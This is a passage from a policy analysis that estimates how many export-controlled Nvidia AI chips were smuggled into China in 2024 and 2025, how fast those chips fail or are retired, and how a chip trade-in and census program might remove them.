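The evidence for a 25 percent detection rate is thin. Epoch AI drew on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than smuggled drugs because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That seems right, and the Supermicro indictment is an example. But a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion it usually misses, and nobody has done anything similar for AI servers.

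Big and small schemes may also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. If a $2.5 billion scheme is much easier to notice than a $2 million one, investigators may already know about most of the big ones, and multiplying everything by four would overstate the total. But it could understate the total if big schemes are harder to detect because they have better lawyers, real data centers and help from inside the seller.

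### The resale market in China

Epoch AI's second estimate doesn't use the detection rate, but it also relies on a large guess. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers can look for customers fairly openly, and journalists can find the sellers. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

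Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, following the CNAS paper. For 2025 it widened the range to 20 to 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It assumed that an ordinary seller moves between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of the two 2024 ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives about 120,000 chips. A few very large sellers pull the average well above that. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth in three months of 2025, when the H20 was also off the market, and Epoch AI raised its ceiling for those months to include sellers of that size.

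Some buyers bypass these sellers and arrange their own imports. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through the market and scaled up its result to cover the rest. Its median estimate was 700,000 H100e over the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The volume per seller is the weakest part of the estimate. A broker who thinks a reporter may be a customer has reason to exaggerate, and several brokers may offer the same stock. Even a truthful figure from one seller reveals little about the others, since one may have 300 chips and another 10,000.

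### Combining the two estimates

Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from the range Epoch AI gave it, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, given those ranges. Epoch AI then averaged the totals from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it includes indictments with specific quantities.

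The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though the diversion figure has more weight, because averaging two distributions with long tails of very high values tends to raise the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, since an extreme draw from one distribution is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other.

That narrowing is justified only to the extent that errors on the two sides are independent, and the two sides share some evidence. Five of the alleged smugglers appear in both datasets, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how much the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 overlap with those in the Supermicro case. The range should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

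The total corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 were diverted in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of two-thirds. Their estimated computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

Under the median estimate of smuggling, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents through legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips could make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half of the total. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

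The 660,000 H100e made up only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to approach the largest American cloud companies. Smuggling can therefore matter a great deal to China's AI developers without changing the overall balance of computing power much.

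### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was about an even chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. In their 2025 paper, they put the median for that year at around 140,000, more than ten times as high, with a 90 percent interval from about 20,000 to 800,000.

They also used a Monte Carlo simulation, but built it around two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send part of what they buy to China.

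Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers claimed a combined stock of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, but elsewhere write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Their own simulation gives a much less certain result, though the reporting behind it describes large deals. Allen, a policy researcher who testified before the House science committee, cited interviews by The Information with eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. At the $50,000 per H100 that one broker reportedly charged, the eight networks' transactions would total at least 16,000 chips.

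Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward through 2025. He arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100e, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI set the medians side by side:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
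| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent were Hopper chips such as the H100, while the CNAS model assumed 67 percent and included more of the older A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk assumed more H100s and fewer Blackwells than Epoch AI did. Epoch AI's assumption for 2025 is better supported, since the Supermicro indictment includes Blackwell B200s and the Financial Times found them widely available in China.

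The three chip counts are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for the resale part of its estimate, so an error in the CNAS assumptions could affect all three.

ChinaTalk's estimate also gives smuggling a smaller share of China's computing power than Epoch AI's does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at around 2.7 million H100e, so 452,000 smuggled H100e would be 17 percent. Much of the difference comes from including rented chips, which supply two-fifths of the total by the later estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Without them, smuggled chips would be a little over a quarter, not far from Epoch AI's third. A colleague of Zakaria's tried to check the 2.7 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI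 industry needs, and got 2.8 million. But the colleague published this figure a day after the first and admitted to "much more vibes-based guessing", so it only weakly supports the 2.7 million.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted on a significant scale. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. According to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, he told members of Congress that the systems were too large to move easily between countries and that nobody would risk losing access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. He told reporters that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

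The argument about weight applies to the largest product, a rack with 72 chips, but smugglers can move smaller units. A single courier carried Hao Global's first 60 circuit boards. Heavy machines are not much of an obstacle, since freight companies move them every day. In the Taiwanese case over 74 diverted servers, one defendant allegedly wrote, "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift, electric preferred". The people charged in that case include an Nvidia employee.

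In November 2026 Bloomberg found evidence that even one of the big racks had reached China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a company had pledged a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data center as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. Bloomberg entered the serial number in a public warranty database, and it matched a model made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. It is unclear how the rack got to Shanghai. We can't estimate from one rack how many were smuggled, but it shows that size alone did not prevent smuggling.

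The claim that there was no evidence of diversion was already hard to defend in 2025. Singapore police arrested three men that February over servers that may have gone on to China. In July, Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said of the smuggling to lawmakers, "It's happening". Since then, Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun have pleaded guilty in the United States.

Nvidia has a stronger case about scale. Based on Hsu's plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, less than half a percent of its estimated total. Sun's plea concerns a far larger scheme but does not establish how many of Company-1's servers ended up in China. Most of the 660,000 H100e estimate is based on allegations that no court has tested and on smuggling that nobody has observed. The guilty pleas so far are therefore consistent with a true number near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

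It would be harder to argue that Nvidia would have noticed a large diversion. Four Nvidia executives told Allen in 2025 that the company checked whether customers had enough electricity for the chips, who their backers were and whether they had Chinese owners. Yet The Business Times reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. It also cites shipping records showing that Megaspeed was sent more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips in the eight months after Nvidia put it on a block list. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require foreign buyers to use software that locates their servers.

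### Data centers planned around restricted chips

Chinese planning and financing documents also indicate demand. In July 2025 Quartz reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, without the required US licenses. That is about a quarter of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. According to Thomas in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit*, Reuters has since identified $3.2 billion worth of Chinese AI projects built around restricted Nvidia processors.

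These figures should not be added to the estimates above. They count planned chips, which may never have arrived, and any that did may already be in the case databases or the resale estimate. Developers may also have named top-end hardware in their plans to attract money or local support. Such plans can far exceed supply. Local media described the Shanghai site where Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack as designed for up to 800,000 servers. With eight AI chips in each, it would hold 6.4 million, several times the highest estimate of chips smuggled in, so the plan must rely on other hardware or be largely aspirational.

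Still, the plans suggest that developers expected to be able to buy the chips, and some financing records describe machines already in use. According to filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

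Chinese AI models are less useful as evidence of smuggling. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* describes an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs in the published weights of several Chinese models that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. But those chips could have been in Malaysia, where Chinese companies could generally rent them legally at the time.

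### Estimates that reach into 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the newer figures come with less explanation of the methods behind them. The largest comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not including the chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. They rely on a model that the firm sells to subscribers, and they do not say which years the total covers.

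Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million GPUs. The Supermicro case gives another conversion. Grunewald reports that Company-1's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100e. The H100e figure is above the top of Epoch AI's interval, though some of the difference could be chips that arrived in 2026. Without a published method, there is no good way to choose between the two estimates.

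Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, in public trade statistics, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 100,000 chips, which is plausible for one route.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, puts the 2026 value visible in trade statistics at $11 billion or more. If most of that is smuggled AI hardware, smuggling has grown a great deal, since the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations together come to only about $4.2 billion over two years. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because the average price of those from Malaysia and Indonesia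 was $350,000 to $450,000.

That is a reasonable inference about what the machines are, but a high price does not show that a shipment was illegal. Some of the money could be for licensed chips, since US officials have approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced ones to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Mismatched records can also have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server made in Taiwan and sold on from Malaysia will look different in the two countries' statistics.

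Grunewald cites a report in The Information in which two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chair, said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If that is true, one network would account for more than half of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, but it is unclear how much this figure overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China through disguised shipments in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's April report gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper bound of about 1.1 million.

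The rate of smuggling may also have changed sharply late in 2026. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If the halt continues, the smuggling rate from the first eleven months of the year will be a poor predictor of later rates.

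## How long installed chips keep running

Epoch AI estimates the stock at 660,000 H100e. The share still running in 2030 depends on how often the chips break and when their holders switch them off. Figures for yearly losses range from less than 1 percent to 30 percent. Half of the stock would be gone in a little over two years at 30 percent, while nearly all of it would still be running at the end of the decade at 1 percent.

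### Failure, retirement and depreciation

A chip fails physically when it stops working and nobody can repair it at a reasonable price. Its holder may also retire it while it still works, because a newer chip would earn more from the same electricity. Accounting depreciation spreads the purchase price over several years of a company's accounts and does not take the chip out of use.

Depreciation schedules are a poor guide to how many smuggled chips are still running, because a chip does not stop working when its book value reaches zero. Much of the public argument about chip lifespans nevertheless concerns depreciation. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an estimate by the investor Michael Burry that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites a partner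 at the investment firm Research Affiliates who believes the hardware is worthless in as little as three years. If both are right, these companies are less profitable than they appear.

### The Titan supercomputer and the 30 percent rate

The 30 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, in which computing hardware wears out at a rate of 0.3 a year. Epoch AI based this rate on a study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Those GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Dividing one by 2.8 gives 0.36, which Epoch AI rounded down.

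Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016 because of an unusual problem. Silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. GPUs failed more often if they were farther from the cool air or if the job scheduler kept them busier. *GATE* reports that replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer.

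Even for Titan, 30 percent a year looks too high. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Only 4,220 of them, or 22 percent, had a recorded failure. At a rate of 0.3 a year, about 70 percent would have failed within four years. The most likely explanation is that the 2.8-year average covers only the GPUs that failed.

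Oak Ridge might have replaced some GPUs that had no recorded failure but would have failed soon. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs for 18,688 positions, so Oak Ridge must have installed at least 11,000 replacements. Even if every one of them had replaced a dead GPU, the failure rate over nearly seven years would be only about 9 percent a year.

Another supercomputer, Blue Waters in Illinois, used the same model of GPU, mostly from the same manufacturing batch. Bode, King and colleagues report in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* that only 123 of its more than 4,200 GPUs needed replacement in eight years, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. About two-thirds of its GPU failures required only a reboot. Failures became more common in later years, which Bode and colleagues attribute to age.

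Two sets of nearly identical GPUs had very different replacement rates, probably partly because of the conditions in each building. This makes it harder to predict how long smuggled chips will last, because outsiders rarely know how well the chips are cooled.

### The 9 percent rate from Llama 3

The 9 percent annual failure rate often cited for newer chips comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory over 54 days. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.34 percent of the number of GPUs, or about 9 percent when scaled up to a year. Data Center Dynamics lists another 36 interruptions from other GPU parts, which would raise the annual rate to between 10 and 11 percent.

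The primary source, Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts interruptions to the training job, so the 9 percent figure is clearly a rate of interruptions and not of permanent losses. Thousands of GPUs were working in step, so a fault in one could stop them all, even if the faulty GPU worked again after a restart. A GPU with a recurring fault could also be counted several times. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. The software may sometimes have swapped out a faulty server, so the small number of interventions does not show that every GPU survived.

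Shilov also quotes an unnamed Google architect as saying that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, though he could not verify the person's identity. The software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the quotation to what was probably a paid interview for investors, where a speaker has reason to sound certain. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, he points out that over 95 percent of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled cages lasted at least three years.

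### Field data from 2025 and 2026

More recent data suggest that permanent failures are fairly rare. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory, the two causes behind the 9 percent figure, accounted for 30 percent of these interruptions. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Meta had fixed some causes of failure and become quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs. This count also includes repeated faults on the same machines. The paper traces 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines.

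*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during training, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent of failures. If restarts resolved the same share of the Llama 3 interruptions, at most about 2.4 percent of the GPUs a year would have needed anything more, such as a reset, repair or replacement.

The evidence from running trained models is similar. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks of a commercial service and records 4,443 restarts in which the GPUs needed no reset. The median recovery took four minutes, and faults that required a GPU reset were rare. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that GPU errors on Delta, an academic supercomputer, wiped out only 320 GPU-hours of useful work in total.

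Newer chips may have shorter lives than older ones. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. But newer chips are better at containing such errors, so an error may end one program but leave the chip usable.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on old chips. They bought 128 used Nvidia V100s, a model from two generations before the H100, and ran them for a year. Only one GPU failed, or 0.8 percent. Their reported annual failure rate of 6.25 percent also counts the failures of five CPUs and two network cards. They had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and discarded the weak ones, and one failure is too few for a precise rate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPUs wear out within three years.

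This evidence seems most consistent with about 1 to 3 percent of well-cooled chips failing permanently each year during their first several years. Nine percent is better treated as a cautious estimate of failure and retirement combined. A rate of 30 percent would require bad conditions, a shared defect or holders who quickly retire working chips. None of these studies covers old H100s, so wear could still accelerate as the chips age.

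### When a working chip is no longer worth running

Electricity often limits how many chips a large data center can run. Its operator may have money for more chips but no more power to run them, so each old chip uses power that a newer one could use more efficiently. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, a Blackwell chip that supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. Replacing A100s with B100s would then yield two and a half times as much work from the same electricity. If the extra revenue covers the price of the new chips, the operator should replace the old ones even if they still work perfectly.

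*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that older chips will soon stop being worth running. It reports that H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour in December 2025, down from a peak of more than $8, and A100s for $1.35. It describes these prices as little more than operating costs. It cites an index on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as older ones, and concludes that where power is scarce, running H100s will stop making sense at any rental price.

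But the electricity for an H100 costs far less than $2.10 an hour. The chip draws about 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the rest of the server and the cooling tripled that, the total would be only 21 cents. Operators also pay for buildings, networks and staff, but an owner who switches off one server avoids few of those costs. The efficiency advantage of newer chips also depends on the workload. When Cao and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model, Blackwell B200s used only about a quarter less electricity than H100s for the same output, even though the B200s ran newer software.

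So far, even companies that can buy the latest chips have kept many old ones. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud division claimed that the division had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Ma cites a note in which the research firm Alpine Macro says that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. Software updates have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Operators may be keeping old chips because demand is high or new chips are scarce, and a glut of new chips could lead them to retire the old ones.

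### Chips that are hard to replace

An owner who can't buy a better chip has less reason to retire an old one. If a Chinese company with no supplier retires an H100, the slot stays empty, whereas an American cloud company might install a Blackwell. The Chinese company therefore has reason to keep the H100 running as long as it produces more value than its power and upkeep cost.

Few Chinese companies are completely cut off, though. They can buy Chinese chips, rent computing power, wait for licensed H200s or look for smuggled Blackwells. Each of these makes it easier to give up an old H100, which the holder can often sell to somebody with fewer options. A chip sold this way stays in the country's stock.

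Better enforcement could also slow attrition. If fewer new chips arrive, holders will keep the old ones longer, and this will offset part of the reduction.

Smuggled chips are harder to keep in repair, because Nvidia does not support restricted products and even ordinary operators rely heavily on their suppliers. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on hardware failures, cites reports from IBM that 2 to 5 percent of hardware fails each month and that many cases need repair by the vendor. If none of the failed hardware returned to service, an operator would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in a year. Those failures include many parts other than GPUs, and some can be fixed without the vendor. But if a server's power supply fails, its chips are unusable until someone finds a replacement part.

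Holders can get around some of this by taking parts from other machines. After Cray stopped making spares for Blue Waters, its operators stocked up on complete racks that other customers had retired. A smuggler's customer can do the same on a smaller scale, for example by using parts from one broken server to repair two others.

Holders can also keep using chips that are starting to fail. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) recommends running them at lower speeds or giving them short jobs that are easy to repeat. It describes one machine that lost contact with its GPUs three times in ten months. A cloud company might scrap a machine like that, but a laboratory that can't replace it would probably keep it for less important work.

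In the first several years, while most chips still work, a shortage of replacements probably matters more than a shortage of repairs. Later, a holder without spares could lose machines quickly.

### What old chips can and cannot do

Second-hand prices roughly show how useful buyers think an old chip still is. According to Cao and colleagues, a V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026. A 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Used H100s cost about $18,500. These are open-market prices, and a chip that is illegal to export to China could be worth much more there.

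The $60 V100s were still useful. Cao and colleagues spent about $32,000 on their system in 2024, including servers and networking, and used it to run the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama model. The table shows the throughput per GPU of each system they tested. Tokens in the table are words or parts of words.

| GPU | Price | Tokens per second per GPU, 8B model | Tokens per second per GPU, 70B model |
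|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB) | $60 | 1,750 | 12 |
| A100 (80 GB) | $5,800 | 12,500 | 1,080 |
| H100 | $18,500 | 29,300 | 2,490 |
| B200 | $75,000 (new) | 62,700 | 4,630 |

An H100 does about 8 times as much arithmetic per second as a V100. It produced 17 times as many tokens on the small model and about 210 times as many on the large one. The main difference between the two models is that only the small one fits in a V100's 16 gigabytes of memory. Cao and colleagues had to divide the large model among as many as 80 GPUs, each of which did part of the calculation and passed its result to the next. This keeps many GPUs busy when there are many requests at once, but each token still has to go through every stage.

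The V100s also used about 30 times as much electricity per token as H100s on the large model. At US prices, their electricity cost $0.20 per million tokens, and adding the price of the GPUs, spread over three years, brought the total to $0.26. One commercial provider was charging $0.88 for similar output, so the old chips could still make money, at least before staff and building costs. Cao and colleagues calculate much lower costs for China, but their figures imply an electricity price of less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which seems too low.

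A stock of old chips can therefore run small models cheaply and larger ones slowly. It would be poorly suited to running the largest current models or training new ones. Cao and colleagues did not test training, but training requires even more memory than running a model does, as well as constant communication between GPUs, and the V100 is limited in both.

The A100 is probably a better guide than the V100 to how smuggled H100s will age. It is about two years older than the H100, has as much memory in its larger version, and produced more than 40 percent as many tokens as the H100 on the 70-billion-parameter model. If H100s age in the same way, they will still be able to run many useful models in 2028. How useful they are after that will depend largely on how much memory the best models need.

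### From attrition to the size of the stock

With a constant attrition rate and a steady inflow, the stock after t years is:

S(t) = S₀e^(−rt) + (n/r)(1 − e^(−rt))

S₀ is the starting stock, r is the attrition rate, and n is the number of chips that arrive each year. The S₀ term gives the number of original chips still running, and the rest gives the number of later arrivals still running. Losses apply continuously to a shrinking stock, so a rate of 30 percent removes about 26 percent of the original chips in the first year. The stock settles at n/r, where yearly losses equal arrivals.

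The table starts from 660,000 H100e and compares no inflow with a hypothetical 200,000 H100e a year.

| Attrition rate | Half-life | After 5 years, no inflow | After 5 years, 200,000 a year | Long-run level, 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 568,000 | 1.5 million | 6.7 million |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 421,000 | 1.2 million | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 147,000 | 665,000 | 667,000 |

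An inflow of 200,000 H100e a year would be less than half the estimated 480,000 for 2025. At 30 percent annual attrition, it would almost exactly replace the losses, but at 9 percent the stock would still nearly double in five years. To prevent that growth, enforcement would have to cut the inflow to about 59,000 a year, an eighth of the 2025 level.

The starting figure is somewhat too high, because it counts arrivals. A bigger problem is the assumption of a constant loss rate. Hardware often has a burst of early failures, then a long period with few failures, then more as it wears out. A shared defect like Titan's can cause thousands of failures within a year or two. Operators also tend to retire chips in waves, when a new generation becomes available or a data center runs out of power. If every chip lasted exactly six years, the stock would barely shrink at first, then disappear within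 about two years. At a constant loss rate of 9 percent a year, 58 percent of the stock would remain after six years.

The formula also treats a chip as either fully working or gone, although a slowed-down H100 or one waiting for a spare part is somewhere in between. Finally, the formula treats n and r as independent, but holders would probably keep old chips longer if supplies were scarcer.

### Share of world computing power

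The diverted stock's share of world computing power can fall much faster than the stock itself, because the rest of the world keeps adding chips. If 660,000 H100e was about 3 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, that total was roughly 22 million. If the world total doubled every year and smuggling stopped, the diverted stock would fall by 36 percent in five years at 9 percent annual attrition, to 421,000 H100e. Its share of world computing power would fall by 98 percent, to about 0.06 percent.

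The share matters most for competition. A company trying to train the world's best model needs computing power comparable to its rivals', so a fixed number of old H100s will help it less each year. The same is true of a cloud business competing on price.

The number of working chips matters more when a task needs a fixed amount of computing. Simulating a weapon, or running an existing model to look for weaknesses in a power company's software, takes the same amount of computing no matter how many chips the rest of the world has. For tasks like these, the stock can become more capable as it shrinks if software improves quickly enough. *GATE* assumes that AI software is becoming about 70 percent more efficient each year. If old chips got the full benefit, a stock that lost 9 percent of its chips in a year could still do about 55 percent more work. In practice they would get less, since developers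 write much of the new software for newer chips with more memory. But even a 10 percent gain in efficiency would make up for losing 9 percent of the chips.

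## What a trade-in program removes and what it leaves

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that export controls do nothing to reduce a smuggled chip's potential for misuse. A trade-in program would act directly on chips already in use. It would offer owners credit or a new, governable chip for each old one, then destroy the old chip or refit it with controls.

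Nobody appears to have published a costed plan for such a program. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest. They focus on a tamper-resistant processor that would let outsiders verify what an AI chip had been doing, and discuss older chips only briefly. They want a census of existing chips and hope that some fraction could then be returned for retrofitting. They give no price, timetable or estimate of how many owners would take part. The program below fills in the missing steps as an illustration, using participation rates that are assumed rather than forecast.

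### From census to replacement

Aarne and Petrie would build the census from chip makers' sales records and any registries that governments already have. They expect high coverage to be fairly easy to achieve, because a few multinational companies hold most AI chips in a limited number of large data centers and already keep records for export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates proposed controls by how soon they could work, also considers chip registries feasible in the near term. It adds that officials can already use customs data to look for the countries and companies that diverted chips pass through.

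Sales records show only where a chip started out, so owners would also have to declare what they hold now. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty to prevent superintelligent AI, lists tools that a government could use at home. The government could require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, examine distributors' financial records, and interview technicians who know how to build data centers. Washington has few of these powers in Malaysia and none in China. It would need the host government's help, or would have to make a declaration a condition of buying more chips.

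Comparing what chip makers sold with what owners declared would be useful in itself. For Megaspeed, that comparison turned up about 50,000 GPUs that nobody could account for. A census would allow the same comparison for every buyer, and might replace some of the guesswork in today's smuggling estimates. The gap would still overstate diversion, since it would include scrapped chips and honest resales that nobody recorded.

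A census also goes out of date quickly. CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, reexports and changes of ownership. Plan A, a proposal for joint US-Chinese control of AI, is stricter and would require buyers to register, accept inspections and get government permission to resell, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Checks on where chips are and who is using them could follow within about a year, according to the schedule in IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

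The organizers then have to decide which chips qualify. The census can include lower-end chips than the offer does, because an extra registry entry costs little, but a V100 that sells for $60 is hardly worth buying once shipping is included. A100s and H100s will be useful for years. The rules should probably also require that a chip works, that its maker sold it before a cut-off date, and that the applicant has owned it for some time.

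A trade-in program could pay in cash, credit or new chips. Anyone can use cash, including a smuggler. Credit toward a new chip is worth much less to someone who can't lawfully receive one, so it is safer for the organizers but also keeps out most holders of diverted chips.

To prove ownership, an applicant would match each chip's serial number to an invoice and to the chip maker's records. Inspectors should read the number electronically from a running chip, because stickers can be removed, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro warehouse with a hair dryer. Ownership of second-hand chips is harder to prove, because each earlier sale needs a record and honest owners may be missing one.

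The program then has to take the old chip out of circulation permanently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call for verified decommissioning of any AI chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, as with chemical and nuclear materials, so that nobody quietly resells it. Refitting old chips instead would waste less hardware, but a refitted chip counts as removed only if its owner can't undo the refit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that new firmware could let existing chips support a licensing system within a year, provided they have three fairly common security features. *If Anyone Builds It* allows one to two years for retrofitting, and only if someone is already tracking the chips.

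A data center can't stop serving its customers for weeks while it waits for new machines, so the replacements would have to arrive first, in batches. The owner would leave a deposit until inspectors had seen the old chips destroyed. Small owners could have a cheaper option under the draft treaty, which would move small clusters into larger, monitored data centers and let the owners keep using their chips remotely. That might change very little for an owner who already rents out computing power.

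### When an owner would accept

An owner should trade in a chip only if the following holds:

T > max(E, R) + U + pL

T is the value of the offer to the owner. E is what the chip would still earn after running costs, and R is its resale price; the owner compares the offer with whichever is higher. U is the value to the owner of operating unmonitored. The last term, pL, is the expected loss from revealing how the owner got the chip, where p is the probability that the exchange exposes something damaging and L is the resulting loss.

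Suppose a data center in Malaysia lawfully owns 1,000 H100s and has nothing to hide. Used H100s sold for about $18,500 in early 2026, according to Cao and colleagues. If each chip's remaining earnings are worth about the same, and the owner would pay $1,000 per chip to avoid monitoring, the owner should accept any credit above $19,500 per chip, such as $20,000. If the data center is short of electricity, it may have wanted newer chips anyway.

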